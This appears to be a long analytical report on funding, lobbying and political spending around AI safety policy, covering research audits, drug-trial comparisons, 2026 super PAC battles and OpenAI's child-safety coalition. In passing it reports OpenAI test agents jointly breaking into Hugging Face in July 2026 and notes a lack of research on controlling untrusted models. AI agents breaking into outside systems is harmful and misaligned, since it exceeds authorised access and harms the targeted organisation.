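Holman and Bruner then simulated a research community in which funding only lets researchers run more experiments and never affects anyone's beliefs. Newcomers tend to learn their methods from the most productive researchers. In a simplified version, 20 researchers run 75 experiments each, and four of them use a method that makes the drug look better than it is, so that method accounts for 20% of the experiments. If a company pays each of those four to run 100 more, their share rises to 37%, and so does the chance that a newcomer learns their method. Over many rounds, the community becomes less likely to reach the truth. The effect disappears if everyone uses the same method to begin with, because the company then can't choose researchers by their method.

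To tell whether funding changed researchers' views or went to people who already agreed with the funder, one needs to know what they thought before they were funded. If grant winners and narrowly unsuccessful applicants held the same views beforehand and differed afterwards, the grant probably changed the winners' minds. If they already differed, the funder probably chose people it agreed with. Another approach is to compare studies of the same question that had different funders. Studies of AI research have mostly lacked such data and relied on interviews, counts of papers and funding records.

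### What the policy experts described

In 17 interviews in January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues showed policy experts a table of ways industry can affect policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 interviews. Interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would mean losing an "arms race" with China, or presenting safety and innovation as opposites. Some thought companies also steered discussion towards engineering details, where they know more than anyone else, and chose convenient measures of success, such as treating the demographic diversity of people in generated pictures as the main test of ethical AI.

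Advocacy, which came up in 13 interviews, means dealing with policymakers directly through lobbying, private meetings and dinners. Information management, which came up in 9, means controlling what policymakers can know. For instance, OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies can pick flattering examples of responsible use to suggest that rules are unnecessary.

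Academic capture (10 interviews) means influencing academics who go on to influence policymakers. A company might endow a professorship, pay for a research centre or buy a professor out of teaching. Much of what the interviewees described was companies choosing academics who already agreed with them. One said that companies can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" and need not pay anyone to change their mind. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a group of strong critics of corporate influence at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had. The researcher told the story to show how common such ties are, but it also shows that people with such ties can remain critical.

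Wei and colleagues found their interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and referrals, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Other experts might have given different counts, and the table may have prompted people to name mechanisms they would not otherwise have raised. The interviewees were also more cautious than the counts suggest, since most did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. Most feared weak rules or none, while only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

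The study covers only companies' influence on policy, though Wei and colleagues acknowledge that other special interests can affect it too. The work was done at a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy has funded, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for it. That is no reason to doubt the interviews, but it means researchers at a donor-funded centre studied the influence of companies and not of donors.

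### What companies and universities publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With help from an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI as research on safety and reliability. They split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

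By this measure, the companies published fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the universities (1,527 against 3,578) but received about 50% more citations. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities, so a researcher who reads the best-known safety papers is mostly reading the companies' work.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for eight subjects where AI products already in use might do harm. The table gives the number of papers on five of them, with their share of each group's generative AI papers.

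| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |

Relative to their output, the companies published about a third as much on misinformation as universities did, but twice as much on hallucinations and coding errors, which make a product harder to sell. That fits a commercial explanation well. Across all eight subjects, however, the gap was much smaller (6% of university papers and 4% of company papers), so working for a company cannot explain most of the neglect. Either academics follow the companies' lead or something else puts both groups off, such as the lack of data on how people use these products. A keyword search also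 misses papers that describe the same problem in other words.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts existential risk first. Their counts cannot separate these causes, since an Anthropic researcher may study alignment because the company wants it or may have joined Anthropic to study it. The companies also devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for the universities.

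*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looked more closely at what companies gain from safety research. It sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one (39%) were about better ways of using human feedback in training, and 19 (24%) were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to turn a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand. Another 10 were about making models robust to unusual inputs, and 9 were about testing for dangerous capabilities. None specifically addressed safety among several interacting AI systems or how to control a model that its developer does not trust.

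Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful to customers and less likely to offend them, so companies have at least two of these incentives to work on it. Interpretability may help them comply with rules that require AI decisions to be explainable. Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to progress slowly without outside money: interactions among AI systems, building small misbehaving models for researchers to study, and designing systems that are safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs.

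The first of those gaps looks more serious since OpenAI's test agents worked together to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. But Delaney and colleagues could count only published papers, and their count stops two years before the break-in. Companies may keep safety research private because it would help competitors or attackers, or because nobody has time to write it up.

The two reviews disagree about what is missing partly because they define safety differently. Delaney and colleagues included only technical work against large-scale accidents and misuse, so a paper on biased medical advice would not normally qualify. Strauss and colleagues included harm from products in everyday use and found the biggest gaps there. They also had funding, from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Donors can choose researchers who care about present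 harms as easily as those who worry about extinction.

### Who pays academics

Abdalla and Abdalla's Grey Hoodie Project (2021) compared technology companies' funding of academic computer science with the tobacco industry's funding of research. A commentary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) shared their concern, especially about AI ethics, but cautioned that nobody knows what the same academics would have written without the money, and concluded that such audits could establish only loose correlations.

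Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) measured industry's control over the inputs to AI research. According to Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs who joined companies rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. These figures are now old, and the "nearly 70%" that commentators still quoted in 2026 appears to describe 2020.

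MIT Sloan reported that Thompson worried academics were being priced out of the field. A professor who cannot afford to train a large model has to study something cheaper or find a company to work with. High prices can therefore redirect research without any funder selecting or influencing researchers, and companies affect the agenda even of professors they do not fund.

More recent audits cover more papers but don't establish cause. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examines about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers became more common, drew more citations than unfunded ones and were more insular in what they cited. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) finds a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing, one of AI's largest branches, but does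 not treat such conflicts as a problem in themselves.

There is more detailed evidence on social media research, which involves some of the same companies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It checked whether any author had worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recently enough that the journal's rules called for disclosure. Of the 295 articles, 49% had such ties, but only 20% disclosed any. Among the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

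Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms and networks behave. Social media companies would presumably prefer scientists to examine users' choices rather than the companies' own designs, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot definitively show that industry redirected research. Companies may just find it easier to provide data for one kind of study. Support was also concentrated, with a tenth of the authors accounting for 79% of the total years of industry funding and collaboration, as one would expect from Holman and Bruner's account of selection.

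### The comparison with drug trials

Medicine has much better evidence on how funding affects results. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

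Poor methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less often.

The review does not rule out an innocent explanation, that companies pay to test drugs they have good reason to think will work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with a rival, Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials that Wyeth did not fund. Across 509 published trials of psychiatric drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective relative to its comparators when its manufacturer or marketer was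 involved.

Oostrom also found that companies tended to fund more effective drugs and to test them against weaker competitors. The 49% effect excludes both advantages. Most of it came from publication bias, because sponsors were more likely to publish trials in which their drug did well. This bias can arise even if every trial is run honestly. The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes missing results easier to notice.

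Industry funding does not always push results to favour the sponsor's product. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a review of animal experiments on cholesterol drugs, reports favourable results in 47% of studies with industry money and 72% of those without. The samples were small and the difference could be due to chance. One possible reason for it is that companies use animal results to decide whether to begin expensive human trials, and lose money if those results are too optimistic.

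Drug trials are also unusually easy to compare. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most declare their funding, and that trials within a field are often similar enough to combine. AI safety papers share no outcome measure comparable to a depression score, and nobody can run a trial of a recommendation to license AI developers. It would therefore be wrong to apply Cochrane's 1.27 or Oostrom's 49% to AI research.

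The lesson about publication applies better to AI. A company that ran ten safety tests and published only the seven with reassuring results would mislead the public without falsifying anything. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons. The nearest equivalent to Oostrom's method would be to compare a developer's own safety tests with outsiders' tests of the same model, including any results the developer had not planned to publish.

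### Research paid for by donors

There appears to be no equivalent study of donor-funded AI research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on the direction of AI safety, but this is a claim about the field's history and does not measure the effect of grants. The accusation that foundations have distorted the agenda therefore rests mostly on their size, their stated aims and cases like the grants to RAND and CSET.

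Those cases fit selection better than influence, since Open Philanthropy let RAND's chief executive, who held similar views, decide how to spend its gifts. Judging by Holman and Bruner's model, selection could still change a field considerably, especially if one funder is much larger than the rest, as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) was in 2025.

The drug comparison is weaker for donors than for companies, because a foundation has no product whose sales depend on the result. Donors may still want their beliefs confirmed. A foundation that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on catastrophic risk would find it awkward to learn that the risk was negligible. The same would be true of donors who paid for research on bias that found little of it.

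A researcher could do the missing study fairly cheaply. Open Philanthropy has published many of its grants, so the researcher could compare what grantees wrote before and after their first award. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calculates its grants from its recommenders' estimates, so it might be able to identify applicants that narrowly missed out. If grantees moved closer to the funder's views and these applicants did not, that would be evidence of influence. The hardest part would be scoring policy papers consistently, and the funders would have to release the names of unsuccessful applicants.

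### Remedies and their costs

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. It lets readers discount a paper if they think the funder had an interest in the result, but evidence from social media research suggests that voluntary disclosure fails more often than it works. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also checked the CVs of academics who had edited those articles, and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded these editors. A better rule would require companies and foundations to publish their grants, so that readers did not have to rely on recipients to disclose them. Some private donors might then give less, and companies would reveal something about their research plans.

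Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules alone would curb industry's influence. Disclosure also does little about which research gets funded, since readers can learn who paid for a paper but not which studies went unfunded. Registering studies in advance would help with unpublished results, as it did in medicine, though it takes time. It suits planned safety tests much better than open-ended research, in which scientists often don't know in advance what they are looking for.

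A pooled fund would separate donors from grantees. Companies and foundations would pay into it, and an independent panel would choose the projects. A tenth of Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025 would have provided about $35 million, roughly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent that year. Donors would have to give up control, and some would presumably contribute less as a result. The panel would also need people who understand the subject but have no stake in it. They may be hard to find, since a third of the academic editors in the social media study had industry ties recent enough to require disclosure.

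Independent money can even make selection worse. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, a public agency that funded the most productive researchers gave more to those whom industry had already made productive, and the community reached the truth less often. Results improved when the agency ignored the extra work that industry had paid for. A pooled fund for AI safety would similarly have to discount the extra publications that company computing power or large foundation grants made possible. Holman and Bruner expect scientists to dislike this approach, and it could be unfair to people whose funded work is excellent.

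Public computing power would give academics an alternative to working with a company, at a cost that depends on the research. In early 2024 one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees was already talking about "billion-dollar training runs". One such run would cost nearly three times what Coefficient spent on AI safety in 2025, and a government that wanted universities to keep up with the frontier would have to pay for such runs repeatedly. But much useful work is far cheaper. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve interpretability methods without using the largest models, so a modest public facility could support that work well.

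To study most of the subjects in Strauss and colleagues' table, academics need to know how people use AI products, which they could not learn from having more computing power. Strauss and colleagues propose graded access to the companies' records. Approved academics would see limited samples with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. The companies would need some legal protection, because the records might contain evidence for lawsuits against them, but that protection might make it harder for people harmed by a product to sue.

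## Do lobbying and political spending support the charge of capture?

A company's lobbying letters and campaign spending are more direct evidence of which laws it wants than its research budget is. If companies promote fear of AI to shut out rivals, as David Sacks and Andrew Ng have charged, they can be expected to spend money supporting strict rules, especially ones that small competitors would struggle to meet. If they talk about safety to avoid regulation, they can be expected to praise rules in general while opposing particular bills, preferably in private or through others. If they mean what they say, their spending can be expected to match their statements even when a rule would cost them money.

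A company that wants to shut out rivals and a company that sincerely fears catastrophe would both pay for strict rules, so the size of a donation doesn't reveal the motive. A company's position on the details of the rules is more useful evidence. A sincere company should accept exemptions for small developers and clauses that hurt its own business, while one that wants to shut out rivals should resist both.

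### Europe and California, 2022–2024

OpenAI's early record looks most like avoidance. In May 2023, about a week after urging the US Senate to regulate AI, Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon took this back. In June, TIME published European Commission documents obtained through freedom of information requests. They included a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent officials in September 2022, which argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not "high-risk" in themselves. That label would have required transparency, traceability and human oversight. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not apply the label to general-purpose models as such, though it gave their developers separate duties.

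OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the Act's aims. Its case for lighter treatment had some merit, since the same model can suggest recipes and screen job applicants, and only the screening is obviously risky. But the company made that case privately while its chief executive was becoming famous for publicly calling for regulation.

AI companies took public positions on California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it exempted nearly every start-up. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that frontier AI safety was a federal matter and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also objected. Elon Musk, who owned a frontier AI company, supported it.

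Anthropic's position changed partly because the bill did. In July 2024 it asked the sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to penalise companies mainly after harm had occurred, rather than for inadequate precautions. Wiener accepted much of this before Anthropic came to view the bill more favourably. Weakening enforcement made little sense if Anthropic wanted the law to keep out rivals, but it also made little sense if Anthropic was convinced that catastrophe was near, because the state would mostly have to wait for harm before penalising companies. Anthropic has since come to favour giving the government power to block dangerous models, arguing in July 2026 that capabilities were advancing too fast for transparency alone (Anthropic, 2026).

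### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In 2025 Musk was suing OpenAI over its conversion from a nonprofit, and OpenAI used the case to subpoena records from nonprofits that had criticised it. NBC News counted at least seven. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about SB 53, a California transparency bill that Encode supported. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said that OpenAI wanted records of the group's conversations with journalists, congressional offices and former employees.

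OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. OpenAI wanted to know who funded such groups and whether they were working with its competitors. Both Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk was behind them.

Kwon could reasonably ask who funded a group that had joined the case, particularly as one of Encode's funders, the Future of Life Institute, had once taken money from Musk. It is much harder to see what messages about SB 53 would have added to the case. A small nonprofit can spend a large part of its budget answering a subpoena, so whether or not OpenAI meant to, it made criticising the company more expensive during a fight over a safety bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, said publicly that this didn't seem great.

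### Two networks in the 2026 elections

The political group Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. According to Fortune (2025), it planned to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. It wants one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports, citing federal election records, that Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, gave it a combined $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. According to the Center for Political Accountability (2026), the group's main super PAC had raised nearly $76 million by the end of June. These gifts would account for almost all of that total.

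The group copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and giving money to allies in both parties. The advertisements need not mention the industry. By June both AI networks had largely avoided mentioning AI in theirs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), and one spot praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies. An advertisement like that does nothing to change voters' minds about AI and is more likely to make one politician grateful or another nervous.

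On the other side, the nonprofit Public First Action is tied to three super PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The network supports transparency rules for frontier developers and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a stronger law.

The spending totals and results below come mostly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published after the November vote.

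| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($50 million); the Brockmans ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million, none of it for elections); Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
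| Spending on Alex Bores | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

An independent tracker run by the writer Molly White puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, less than the groups' own totals (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The tracker leaves out state contests, such as the Florida governor's race, on which Leading the Future spent more than $2 million. This omission accounts for only a small part of the difference, so the groups' own totals probably include other costs.

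Leading the Future's 85% success rate is less impressive than it looks, because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. Most of its general election money went to safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, was the main exception. The networks spent about $23 million on his Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in June, and he lost even though the side backing him spent nearly twice as much as the other. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without electing an opponent of his law. If it hoped to frighten other legislators, the plan seems to have backfired. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the last 10 days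 of June, starting just before the vote, and attributed the surge to a backlash against its rival's tactics. In November, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a Colorado legislator who also wrote a major state AI law, won seats in the House with Public First's help.

Leading the Future's most expensive effort in a competitive general election also failed. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The result is weak evidence of voters' views on frontier safety, since they disliked data centres for many reasons and Republicans were losing across the country. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) found in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks had largely withdrawn from direct support for candidates in most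 general elections.

Even the winners may not vote as Leading the Future hoped. Byron Donalds, whom it had backed for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its biggest beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails on AI.

This is poor evidence that AI money bought the election. But a group that mostly wants to prevent new laws doesn't need a majority. A federal bill has to pass both houses and avoid a presidential veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A few dozen friendly members could help stop or weaken a bill without the public noticing. The midterms therefore can't show whether the spending worked, and the new Congress had not met by early December.

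Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that a small group of AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to nonprofits that do not name their donors, and argues that this money drowns out ordinary voters. The total combines money given for opposite purposes, so it cannot show that the industry was buying one policy. It does support a complaint about private wealth, since even a voter who agrees with Public First may object that a few rich people paid for most of the argument on both sides.

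### Personal gifts and company gifts

OpenAI says the Brockmans' money has nothing to do with the company. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, it said that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that it had no employee-funded political action committee, and that no outside group spoke for it. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had earlier told CNN that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, 2026, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). Altman said he would not donate in 2026 and would like to see money out of politics altogether, but that his side had to be able to fight back if competitors used money to "gang up on us" (Birnbaum, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform*).

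Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* found closer ties than the June statement suggests. Lehane had advised on setting up the group, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied that he had picked one of the group's two leaders. Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, wrote to Transformer in May that four entities funded his project, that OpenAI was "just one of them", and that the corporate funders "all have a say".

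Leading the Future answered that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that Lehane was no longer involved, and that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI. Leamer's messages are good evidence of how an insider saw the relationship, but they don't show that OpenAI paid anything. He may have been treating Brockman's gift as OpenAI's. Many candidates probably made the same assumption, and a donation can influence a candidate who believes a company is behind it, even if it isn't.

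OpenAI's employees did not see the gift as representing their views. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel, the Center for Political Accountability reports, and several researchers gave $5,000 each to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed to oppose Leading the Future. The $220,000 was less than 1% of the Brockmans' $25 million. But after the Bores race, staff objected so strongly that Brockman told them he had no plans to give a second $25 million, which he called "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

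Anthropic itself gave the money, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Neither gift may be used to influence an election, but Public First Action and Anthropic did not mention this restriction at first, and many news organisations reported that Anthropic was funding a rival to Leading the Future's super PACs. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction in April, after the publication asked Anthropic whether it had complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer thought the confusion had probably helped Public First by making it look richer than it was. Anthropic stated the restriction when it announced the second gift.

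The restriction matters less than it seems to, because American tax law lets such nonprofits spend money on elections as long as this is not their main activity. Lawyers usually take that to mean less than half of their spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and stay within the limit. Without Anthropic's gifts, it would need more money for education from others before it could spend as much on candidates. The two kinds of spending are also hard to tell apart. One of its advertisements said that New Jersey "needs leaders like" Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. It could still count as education because it did not tell anyone how to vote.

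Anthropic's staff do spend their own money on elections. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that advocates AI regulation, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). Other employees gave $2.15 million in a single quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. The company also has a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, funded by voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

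Public First's other donors are mostly unknown. When a nonprofit passes money to a super PAC, the filing lists only the nonprofit. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated in April that at least $5.5 million had reached Public First's super PACs this way from undisclosed donors other than Anthropic. By the end of June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, which leaves roughly $60 million from other donors. Public First Action declines to comment on who they are, which is hard for a group that lists transparency as its top policy issue to defend. Leading the Future's super PAC names its donors, although Build American AI does not have to.

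The secrecy also makes it harder to tell why people support strict rules. Some of the unnamed donors may hold shares in Anthropic, which would support Sacks's theory, or none may have a stake in any AI company, which would weaken it. The public cannot find out which is true.

### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition

A dispute over child safety led to the closest OpenAI has come to having a front group. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy organisation, sponsored a California bill to protect minors from chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and technology industry groups opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure with similar provisions, and OpenAI proposed a rival measure that largely repeated existing law.

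CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) explains that whichever measure received more votes would have taken effect. A voter who supported OpenAI's version to protect children could have helped defeat the stricter one. OpenAI and Common Sense avoided this contest by merging their measures in January 2026. The joint version required independent safety audits and banned advertising aimed at children, but it dropped Common Sense's plan to keep minors away from chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation.

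Other advocacy groups complained that the joint measure would shield AI companies from liability. Its sponsors put it on hold in February and turned to the legislature instead, supported by a new political action committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the coalition and was its only funder as of April. In March the coalition emailed child-safety organisations to ask them to endorse a list of fairly uncontroversial priorities. Some later said they had not known how deeply OpenAI was involved, and at least two withdrew when they learned of OpenAI's funding. Gizmodo quotes one nonprofit leader who called the emails "pretty misleading", and reports that OpenAI did not respond to its questions.

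This is the strongest evidence in the record that an AI company presented its own lobbying as a public cause. Legislators listen to parents' groups partly because they assume such groups don't work for the companies concerned. In its June statement, two months after the story appeared, OpenAI asked advocacy groups to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid "astroturfing", disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one. The coalition had not met that standard. OpenAI took care to say in the statement that it had given nothing to super PACs, but it did not mention the coalition.

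In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, a companion chatbot law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* describes it as the first in the country to require independent child-safety audits and annual risk assessments, so it goes further than the measure OpenAI first proposed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), OpenAI said on the day of the signing that the law set meaningful safeguards while keeping useful tools available to teenagers. By then, opposing the law would have achieved nothing. California may have lost a year of protection because of the veto, and the law might have been stricter if OpenAI had stayed out. But children's advocates also welcomed the law,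 which makes it a weak example of capture.

### The companies one by one

OpenAI's conduct until the spring of 2026 fits the theory that safety talk served to avoid regulation. It sought lighter treatment in Europe, opposed SB 1047 and the first child-safety bill, and supported an Illinois bill that would have protected AI companies from liability. After employees objected, it withdrew its support for the Illinois bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. Transformer reports that Build American AI soon endorsed SB 315 as well, and that Leading the Future came to support the RAISE Act after spending millions against its co-author. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Reuters that some industry leaders pay lip service to regulation because they know what the public thinks. Pressure from OpenAI's own staff is a better documented reason for its change and would also explain the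 timing, though Blaettler's explanation may be true of OpenAI too. If OpenAI keeps supporting binding rules before they are certain to pass, the avoidance theory will be much harder to defend.

Anthropic's political spending has mostly matched its public statements, so it is not simply trying to avoid regulation. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first donation, it said the policies it supported did not serve its own interests because they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. It also said transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Exempting other developers counts against the theory that it wants to shut out start-ups. Its commercial interest is clearest in its support for tighter export controls on advanced chips. In July it added measures against "distillation", in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers.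 Both policies would hold back Chinese developers whose free or inexpensive models compete with Anthropic's. National security officials want chip controls for their own reasons, so the company's motives could be mixed, and any capture so far has only been attempted.

Andreessen Horowitz has been the most consistent, arguing for years against state AI laws. A group it backs, the American Innovators Network, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. The firm has rarely claimed to want strict rules, so it is hard to accuse it of using safety as a cover. Its spending is an ordinary attempt to keep regulation light, which would count as capture if it succeeded and harmed the public. The firm also invests in OpenAI, whose turn towards regulation has left two of Leading the Future's main backers with different policy aims.

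Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang lobbied Trump against the federal standards body in 2026. Zuckerberg's Meta had also opposed SB 1047, but Musk had supported it in 2024, so no single theory fits his positions well. If the Wall Street Journal's account is right, their private conversations with the president had more effect on federal AI policy than the two super PAC networks had with more than $110 million. Those conversations also come closer to capture than anything in the election filings, at least for people who think the public needed the standards body.

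## Does attention to catastrophe push present harms aside?

Legislatures have limited hearing days and foundations have limited budgets, so a long fight over frontier AI could leave less time and money for addressing discrimination, fraud or privacy. In 2023 Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said that putting hypothetical harms first shifts "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in June of that year an editorial in Nature urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some executives agreed, including Aidan Gomez of Cohere and Nick Clegg, then at Meta.

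Attention to catastrophe pushes present harms aside only if it causes them to get less action than they would have otherwise. A smaller share of a growing total is not enough to show this. Suppose a committee spends 10 hours a year on AI, 8 of them on present harms. The next year it spends 20 hours, 12 of them on catastrophe. The share for present harms has halved, from 80% to 40%, but the committee still spends 8 hours on them. If the total had stayed at 10 hours and the time spent on present harms had fallen to 4, the critics would have a much better case.

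*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that critics have to show that a supposed effect of talk about extinction is real, that the talk caused it, and that it drew attention away from present harms. One supposed effect is more hype and investment. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction.

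*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one danger of AI usually adds to concern about others rather than displacing it. A parent alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in might become more suspicious of a chatbot sold to children.

### What people worry about after reading about extinction

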